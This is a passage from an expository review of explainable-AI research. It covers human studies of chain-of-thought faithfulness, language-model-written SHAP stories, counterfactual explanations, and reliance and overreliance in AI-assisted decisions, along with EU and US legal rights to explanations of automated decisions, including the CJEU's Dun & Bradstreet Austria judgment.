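To find the real causes, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time from a chain of thought. The model then wrote the later sentence again, with its randomness set to zero. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted one counted as a cause. A second language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only clear cases, rated at most 2 or at least 8. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

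The chains of thought came from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had solved 15 simple maths problems. In each of 50 questions, participants saw the problem, the reasoning so far, a target sentence, and what the target would change to if one earlier sentence were removed. They had to choose that earlier sentence from four options. All 80 participants had a university degree and spoke English as their first language, and the researchers paid the best performers extra.

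On average, participants chose the correct sentence 29 per cent of the time, or between 14 and 15 times out of 50, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Education and experience with AI made no difference. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, it was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

One question shows why the task was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model starts to plan its next step instead of stating the length of a sprint. But another sentence before the target looks like the obvious source because it restates the whole problem, including the 60 metres.

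As in the arsonists' case, the sentence that restates the problem may still have contributed. When it is missing, the model can get the length of the sprints from the problem itself. Some participants may therefore have picked a real source of the information that this test does not count as a cause. They still got the question wrong, since the instructions told them exactly what would count, but they may have understood the text better than the figure of 29 per cent suggests.

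The problems were also very easy for the models, which solved all of them. Jia and Mu found with a smaller model that errors in the written steps rarely change the answer to simple word problems. When James's model drops a filler sentence, it may reach the same answer in a different way. People might do better with hard problems, where later steps depend more on the content of earlier ones. But readers would also have more text to follow, so this needs testing.

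Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text should not be taken at face value. When Alice reads a fluent chain of thought, she may be tempted to decide which sentence mattered most, but participants in the study were hardly better than chance at this, even with only four sentences to choose from.

### Turning numbers into stories

Language models can also rewrite other explanations. Instead of sending Alice a chart of SHAP values, the bank could have a language model describe the values in a paragraph. Martens and colleagues developed this method and called the results *SHAPstories*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the data, the model's prediction and a table of SHAP values, and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered only the most important features and ended with a summary.

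More than 90 per cent of the general audience found the stories convincing, and 83 per cent of data scientists said they would probably use them to explain predictions to such an audience. These are opinions, but Martens and colleagues also ran a survey with right and wrong answers. Participants took the role of a bank employee assessing loan applicants. They answered each of four questions twice, once with a SHAP chart and once with a story about a different applicant:

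- Which one-sentence summary best describes why this person got a good or poor assessment?
- How would a change in two of the features probably affect the model's decision?
- Which statement matches the chart or story?
- Would you give this person credit if your bank accepted only very creditworthy clients?

The first three questions had right answers, and participants got them right significantly more often with the stories. These results are better evidence than self-ratings, and they suggest that many people cannot read a SHAP chart well.

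But most of the survey tested whether people understood the explanation rather than the model. The story ended with a summary, which must have helped participants with the question that asked them to choose one, and they could answer the question about matching statements without knowing anything about the model. Only the question about changing two features concerned what the model would do. If the correct answer to that question came from the SHAP values and not from rerunning the model, the question has the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, because SHAP values may not show whether a small change would raise or lower the output. A participant could then get full marks and still be wrong about the model.

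A story also contains claims that aren't in the chart. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes a *description*, which puts the scores into sentences, from a *narrative*, which links the features to the decision by cause and effect. If a chart gives "two years in job" a value of −3, a description would say that this lowered the score by 3 points. A narrative might say that such a short time in the job suggests an unstable income, which makes repayment less likely, even though the bank's model may contain nothing about unstable income.

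*How good is my story?* (2024) treats such additions as assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP values. It uses a second language model to extract a story's claims so that a program can compare them with the SHAP table where possible. Claims that pass this check are faithful to the table, but the table itself may not describe the model well. The remaining claims can only be judged on whether they sound plausible, and they may be what makes a story easy to remember.

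Martens and colleagues also wrote stories from counterfactuals. Their program blurred a misclassified picture one part at a time until the label changed, and GPT-4 turned the result into an explanation of the mistake. In more than three quarters of 492 responses, the 82 participants rated these stories at least as convincing as their own. The survey did not test whether anyone understood the model better. Greater understanding may not lead to better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found no improvement in accuracy from adding stories to a model's predictions.

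### "Because" and "if only"

A bank could give a rejected loan applicant a causal explanation, such as "we refused the loan because you asked for a large amount", or a counterfactual one, such as "if you had asked for £2,000 less, you would have got the loan". According to *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine alternatives to what happened, several hundred algorithms now generate counterfactual explanations. These explanations are popular partly because of a belief that people find them natural.

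In experiments published in 2023, the psychologist Ruth Byrne and her colleague Lenart Celar tested whether people learn more from counterfactual explanations of an AI system's decisions than from causal ones. Participants saw the information given to the system, its decision and an explanation, and then predicted its decisions in other cases. Some decisions were about alcohol and driving, which most people know something about, and others were about the safety of chemicals. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the system's decisions no more accurately with them. Counterfactual explanations did help more when participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the system's.

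An earlier experiment by Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Byrne had a similar result. Counterfactual explanations helped people predict a simple system better than descriptions that explained nothing, but no better than causal explanations did. Yet people were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that counterfactuals were the better explanation.

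The two kinds of explanation may lead to similar predictions because people can infer part of each from the other. "Because you asked for a large amount" implies that a smaller amount might have worked, but doesn't specify how much smaller. The counterfactual gives a figure, which is more useful to someone who plans to apply again.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a clinical scenario study that compared physicians with people playing patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. These ratings show which explanations people like, but not whether the patient group could have predicted what the system would do if their symptoms changed.

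Doctors' preferences also seem to depend on their work. Most of the ten people interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) preferred scores for the importance of each feature. They found that counterfactuals took longer to understand but could offer more insight. One objected that a counterfactual describes a different patient from the one being treated. This objection is reasonable for a doctor, who cannot change a patient's age, but it would matter less to an engineer who wants to know how the model uses age.

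### What helps people understand

*Length* matters because people have to hold an explanation in mind while they use it. The apartment experiments showed this most directly: people predicted the output of a visible formula better when it had few features. But if the bank tells Alice about only three of 50 contributions, she can remember all three and still be unable to predict what would happen if one of the other 47 changed.

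The right length also depends on how much the reader already knows. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail. They also wanted to know how reliable the prediction and the explanation were, which beginners would find harder to judge on their own.

Prior knowledge can partly protect people from a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI system that explained its skin diagnoses in plain language. The explanations could convince people of a wrong diagnosis, but this effect was much weaker among those with clinical training.

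Knowing the subject can also make a model's mistakes harder to predict. In Celar and Byrne's experiments, people predicted an AI system's correct outputs better in the familiar domain of alcohol and driving than in the unfamiliar domain of chemicals, but they predicted its incorrect outputs worse. They may have predicted what a sensible system would output. Doctors who test an explanation only on cases that the model gets right could therefore appear to understand the model much better than they do.

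*Contrast* helps by narrowing the question. When participants in the diagnostic study wrote their own explanations, they often ruled out other diagnoses, which is consistent with Miller's survey. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open an explanation only if the system's risk rating differed from the clinician's own. The clinician's rating is then the foil, and the question is, for example, why the system chose high risk rather than moderate. A list of what contributed to "high risk" may not answer this, since many of the same facts could also fit a moderate rating. Contrast also takes effort. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) notes that counterfactuals answer a contrastive question but require the reader to think through an alternative.

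Nobody can anticipate every alternative that readers will have in mind, so people also need to be able to ask follow-up questions. Martens and colleagues describe an earlier system, TalkToModel, that interprets a user's question, chooses a suitable explanation method and puts the result into words. If Alice asks whether better credit would have helped, the system can change that entry, run the model again and report that the bank would still have refused her. Running the model again is important because a language model with only its previous story to work from would have to guess, and its guess might sound just as good.

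Before Alice leaves, a member of the bank's staff could also ask her what she thinks would happen if she improved her credit record and applied again. If she expects to get the loan, she has not understood why the bank refused her, even if she is satisfied with the explanation.

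## Experiments on decisions, reliance and trust

Suppose Alice's bank uses its model only to recommend a decision, and a loan officer makes the final decision. An explanation helps if it leads the officer to accept more of the model's good recommendations or reject more of its bad ones. Understanding the model does not guarantee this. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

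Researchers usually test whether explanations help people make decisions by comparing a group that decides alone, a group that sees the model's answer, and a group that sees the answer with an explanation. Some of the model's answers are wrong, and the researchers know which ones. A study without the answer-only group may show only that a good model's answers are useful.

### Accuracy, reliance and error recovery

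A person's *reliance* on a model is how often she follows its answer. *Overreliance* means following it when it is wrong. *Error recovery* is the share of the model's wrong answers that she rejects and replaces with the right one. If the model is right in a share r of the cases,

accuracy = r × (agreement with right answers) + (1 − r) × (error recovery)

Two loan officers can therefore be equally accurate for different reasons. In this example, the model is right about 80 of 100 applications:

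| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations corrected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| Second officer | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

An applicant the model wrongly refused would much rather have the second officer. If an explanation made the second officer behave like the first, a study that reported only accuracy would find no effect.

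Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looked at eight earlier studies in which people worked with a model that gave explanations, and in each one the model alone did better than the people it was helping. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the model's help, but the model alone scored 87.0 per cent, so they would have done better by copying all its answers.

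It is also possible to follow a model the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They measure reliance only where the person's own judgement differs from the model's answer:

reliance = P(person follows the model | the two disagree)

Suppose an officer disagrees with the model on 40 applications, and the model is right on 25 of them while she is right on the other 15. If she follows the model only in the 25 cases where it is right, she gets all 40 decisions right. If she follows it in 25 cases picked at random, she gets about 21 right on average, fewer than the 25 she would get by always following it. She follows the model equally often both times, but in the random case she suffers what Guo and colleagues call *discrimination loss*, because she cannot tell good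 advice from bad. Explanations are supposed to help officers tell the difference, whereas a bank can change how often they follow the model just by instructing them.

In this framework, a perfectly rational officer would gain nothing from an explanation. She would already have the application and the model's answer, and would know how the model performs on every kind of case, so the explanation would add no information. Real officers don't know the model this well and have limited time. If explanations help them, they probably do so by making information easier to use.

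### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer. The first two used visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which a person works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and chooses the missing piece from eight options.

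In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing a model's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
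| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer made the students more accurate, but no more confident. The explanation only raised their confidence. It did not help them catch the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was about 34 per cent both before and after the explanation.

The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the explanation may not have caused all of it. Every student saw an explanation at the third stage, and some might have grown more confident just from looking at the puzzle again. A comparison group that got a third look without an explanation would have shown how much of the rise came from the explanation.

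Students' initial confidence could matter for their later decisions. Those with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to a conflicting answer from the model 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for those with the highest. Confident students' tendency to keep their answer is useful when they are right but harmful when they are wrong.

The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, and the model's answer was right for six of them. Students without help scored 24.6 per cent. The four groups with a model scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and Cohen and colleagues found no significant differences among those four.

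The groups seemed to differ more in how they handled the model's mistakes. Students who saw Claude's explanations agreed with 84.2 per cent of the model's right answers but corrected only 16.2 per cent of its wrong ones. Students who instead saw the probability that DCNet gave to each option agreed with 75.8 per cent of the right answers and corrected 37.5 per cent of the wrong ones. Each student saw four wrong answers, so the average student corrected about 0.6 of them with explanations and 1.5 with probabilities.

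The difference in recovery across the four groups just missed statistical significance (p = .055). If the kind of help made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5.5 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. The groups were so small that the result neither establishes an effect nor rules one out. Even with larger groups, the comparison would be flawed, because the explanations and the probabilities came from different models, and the researchers chose each group's puzzles separately to get six right answers and four wrong ones. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot than DCNet's.

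SmarterArticles' blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) opens with the striking contrast between 16.2 and 37.5 per cent. According to the post, an earlier version of the study claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The current version makes no such general claim.

The probabilities contained more information than the students used. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a rule that accepted DCNet's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent and agreement with right answers to 95.0 per cent, but lowered error recovery from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent. No one has yet tested it on a new group of people.

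### A better result on logic questions

The third experiment had 80 students in four groups. Each student analysed short written arguments in ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. All groups saw answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
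| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and were the only ones to beat the model's own accuracy of 60 per cent. But they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

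The evidence on error recovery is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The paper reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both. Two different measurements are very unlikely to give the same value, so one of the figures is probably a copying error. The separate comparisons between groups support the accuracy result. For recovery, the average student corrected 1.9 of the four mistakes with the model's explanations and 1.1 with the answer alone, a difference of less than one question. The experiment also had no group without help, so it cannot show whether the answer alone was useful.

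Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked better here because the questions were also in words. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but has to turn a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes first. They also point out that the experiments differed in several other ways, including the model.

One difference looks especially important. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain only its top choice, but for the logic questions they asked ChatGPT-5 for a short note on every option. A student who doubted ChatGPT-5's answer could therefore read its notes on the alternatives. Probabilities may also have been less useful for the logic questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

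### Larger studies with no gain in accuracy

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for experiments in which the model was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or, for LSAT questions, a short argument written by an expert.

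For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the model reached 88 per cent. Adding explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than showing them the model's confidence without explanations in any of the three tasks. Still, people often felt that the explanations helped. On the LSAT, 63 per cent of people who saw one version of the expert explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

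The unchanged total hid two opposite effects. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because most people could easily see the model's mistakes about books and so learned to be wary of it.

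Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern with explanations written by GPT-4o. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions, but people followed the model's prediction significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none.

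The researchers then separated the cases where GPT-4o was right from those where it was wrong. The explanations increased reliance on its wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. This would explain why following a fairly accurate model more often did not make people more accurate, but the researchers had not planned the analysis, so it needs repeating. Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further. It mainly slowed people down, perhaps because they found the exaggerated language suspicious.

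Reviews of other experiments suggest that these results are typical. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often add nothing beyond the model's prediction. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

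The lack of a significant gain does not rule out a small one. The neurosurgeons had little room to improve on 87.7 per cent, and a study of 35 people could easily miss an improvement of one or two points. But the larger studies also found no gain in accuracy, so an organisation should not assume that adding an explanation will improve its staff's decisions.

### The cost of checking

Why would explanations help with logic questions but not with puzzles, or with ChatGPT-5's notes but not with an expert's? One account is that people decide whether checking the model is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many earlier explanations took about as much work to check as the task itself, so people had no reason to bother. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

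(chance that the model is wrong) × (gain from correcting it) > effort of checking

If the model is wrong a fifth of the time, a reliable check is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a right answer earns 50 cents, but only up to a fifth of a cent when a right answer earns one cent.

The researchers tested the account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, usually with 80 per cent accuracy. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

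The results mostly fitted the account:

- **Harder tasks.** In the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, highlighted paths reduced overreliance. In small mazes they made no difference, as expected, because people could solve these easily without help.
- **Harder explanations.** When the path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions more than they did with highlighting, and about as much as with no explanation.
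- **Obvious mistakes.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher rewards.** People relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting to help in medium-sized mazes as well, but it did not. They suggested that these mazes were not hard enough. This may be true, but if researchers decide how much effort a check took only after seeing the result, the account can be made to fit any result. They would need to measure the effort first, for example by timing how long people take to verify an answer with each kind of explanation.

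The puzzle results fit the account reasonably well. A paragraph about shapes takes a lot of work to check, and a heatmap shows where a network was sensitive to changes but not whether it found the right rule. ChatGPT-5's notes on the logic questions also fit, because a student could compare each note with a short text in front of her.

The expert explanations are harder to account for, because they were also short and in words, yet students who read them were much less accurate than those who read ChatGPT-5's notes. Cohen and colleagues took them from the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, where they had not helped either. One possible reason is that the experts' texts argued for an answer. One of the researchers had written a supporting argument for each wrong option, in the same style as the argument for the right one. Such a text makes a wrong answer sound better without giving the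 reader a way to test it. ChatGPT-5's notes covered all four options, which may have made comparison easier, or they may have included something useful about the right option even when the model chose another. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by showing some students only the note on the model's chosen option.

Another way to make people check more is to remind them that the model may be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this and two other methods with 400 people, who answered each question alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o. One method highlighted uncertain words in the advice, and the other gave guidance without stating the answer. The methods reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people ignore good advice. Only the reminder helped people distinguish good advice from bad, and only on LSAT questions. People's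 confidence also rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice.

In the maze experiments, a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, but most uses of AI offer no such proof. A loan officer, for example, cannot prove from an application whether the borrower will repay. The simulated AI also had no reasoning of its own, because the researchers drew its paths. The paths therefore helped people check the answers without being faithful to any model, and a faithful explanation of a real model may not help people check its answers in this way.

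### When an explanation reveals a bad reason

An explanation can also help someone judge the model's reason instead of its answer. If the officer at Alice's bank reads "refused because the applicant is a woman", she can see that something is wrong without knowing whether Alice would repay. This check takes almost no effort, but it works only if the explanation is faithful and the officer acts on it.

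A randomised trial described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* came close to testing the second condition. In the trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They sometimes saw predictions from a standard model and sometimes from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations that marked the areas of the X-ray the model had used. When the model was biased, the explanations marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

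Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered about 2 of the lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

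Most of the harm remained even though the cause of the error was shown on the screen. The format may be part of the reason. A clinician who sees a coloured patch over a bone has to work out that the model used bone density to diagnose a lung problem. She then still has to make the diagnosis herself, since knowing that the model had a bad reason does not tell her the right answer. A plain sentence might have worked better. Similarly, the words "because she is a woman" might help a loan officer more than a highlighted box on the form.

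### Trust and acceptance

People who receive a decision, unlike those who make it, usually cannot override the model, but they can accept the result or object to it. Studies of this group often measure trust, and many treat higher trust as a success. But trust is a poor measure of performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on interfaces that forced people to think before following an AI, in which participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

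The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

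On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of the process and to 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, and accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship.

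Whether these results are good news for the legitimacy of courts, as the researchers present them, depends on whether the rulings were right. Reassuring explanations prevent pointless appeals when the court decided correctly, but if they equally reassure people whom the court has wronged, they discourage the appeals that would correct its mistakes and make the legal right to contest a decision less useful. The release describes no group that received a false explanation or a clearly mistaken ruling, so the results cannot distinguish these two effects. The participants also had nothing at stake, and people who had really lost a case might be harder to reassure.

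Explaining a decision does not always make people more willing to accept it. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reports a study by researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia, in which 1,107 delivery-platform riders considered a fine that an AI system had imposed for a late delivery. The researchers varied the explanation in two ways. It either stated what had happened or described how the rider could have avoided the fine, for example by accepting only orders that could arrive on time. It also gave either details of the particular delivery, such as a delay of 3 minutes and 15 seconds, or the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

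Riders accepted the fine more readily when the explanation included either how they could have avoided it or details of their own delivery. When it included both, they accepted the fine less readily. The researchers attribute this to overload, because riders had to think through an imagined alternative and detailed data at the same time. Alternatively, the combination may have felt like blame. A rider whose order left the restaurant late may not like to hear exactly how late he was and that he should have planned better. Testing how much each group remembered could help separate these accounts, since overloaded riders should remember less.

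The newspaper's account also mentions no false explanations. The study would count a rider as accepting a fine whether he learned something useful from a correctly recorded delay or lost money over a delay that never happened.

Researchers can vary the truth of an explanation directly. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a model that recommends insulin doses and lists how much each fact about the patient contributed. In ten cases, the researchers matched the contributions to the wrong facts by shuffling the list, without telling the clinicians. Ten cases are enough to detect only a large effect, but the same method would suit the court study. Some participants could read the real reason for a ruling and others a false one that the case file contradicted. If both groups were equally willing to drop their appeals,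 it would show that participants trusted the explanations whether or not they were true.

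## Explanations owed to people affected by automated decisions

A refused applicant gets only the explanation the company chooses to send, unless the law requires more. Few of these explanations become public, but one in Austria did because the woman who received it went to court.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, describes the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), its judgment in case C-203/22.

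CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B had already disclosed her score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that anything more was protected as a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that what D&B had told her was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score.

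Equal weights don't show which facts helped CK and which harmed her. Suppose a score is the average of three marks out of ten, and a customer gets 9 for her age, 8 for her job and 1 for her address. The weights are equal, but her address brings her average down to 6.

D&B's reply may also have been false. The score it sent CK showed very good credit standing, but she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to pay 10 euros a month. A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that the information D&B gave her was false. D&B may therefore have explained a calculation that had nothing to do with the refusal.

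The 2019 ruling became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that D&B had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
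- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in their thirties alike.

With these CK could have recalculated her own score. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would have tested whether the formula was genuine, because a company can easily invent a formula that gives the right result for one person but would struggle to invent one that fits every customer in a year. It would also have contained information about other people, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much disclosure EU law required.

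### What the Court required

The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that this gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in concise and plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from this duty.

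The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If D&B's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, the company had to explain how it reached the real one.

The Court also held that sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court rejected only the "mere communication" of a formula, so a company may still send one with an explanation.

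The Court then suggested that it might be enough for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, but left that decision to the Vienna court. Such an explanation is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. Like them, the Court did not settle which of the many possible changes a company should mention.

D&B claimed secrecy, but a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

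The judgment gave CK less help with checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that the right would be useless if companies could send false information. The CJEU replied that another part of Article 15 lets people check their own data, but it did not grant CK everything on the expert's list. An authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, but first someone has to suspect a problem. CK had reason to suspect one because a very good score was inconsistent with her being turned down. If D&B had sent her a false explanation of a bad score, she might not have noticed.

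The GDPR right covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A credit agency could say that it only calculates a probability and that the lender decides, while the lender could say that it knows nothing about the calculation. The same court had addressed this earlier, in a December 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. People in CK's position can therefore demand an explanation from the agency.

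### Three European duties

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) compares their wording with the GDPR's.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | Based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
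| Who explains | Whoever controls the processing | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| What they explain | The logic involved, its significance and the expected consequences | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Start date | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, with complications |

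If a loan officer at Alice's bank makes the final decision, the credit directive will be easier for her to use than the GDPR. Under the GDPR, she might have to show that the officer drew strongly on the model's recommendation, which she has no way of knowing. The directive only requires automated processing to be "involved". According to the SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), she will also be able to ask for human intervention, give her own view, and request a review of both the credit check and the decision.

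The lender may have trouble complying if it bought the score from someone else. Górski points out that several companies may share responsibility for a system, and each may know little about the parts the others built.

The directive also limits credit checks to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Górski cites research on credit scores that use people's social networks. If a lender explained that it had considered an applicant's online friends, she could object without knowing how many points they had taken off her score.

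Article 86 of the AI Act covers other areas, such as hiring and education. An employer might have to tell a rejected applicant that a program ranked all the applications, that staff read only the top 50, and that hers placed lower because the program found no relevant experience. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring.

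It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act with a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the article still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

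But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86 before then. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them.

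Even after 2027, many people may have no right to an explanation. The amended Act covers high-risk systems that were already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer that keeps using its current hiring program unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86.

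### Principal reasons in the United States

American law required reasons for credit refusals long before the current interest in explainable AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. This requirement applies whether a person or a model made the decision, and a lender cannot meet it by telling the applicant only that she failed to reach the required score.

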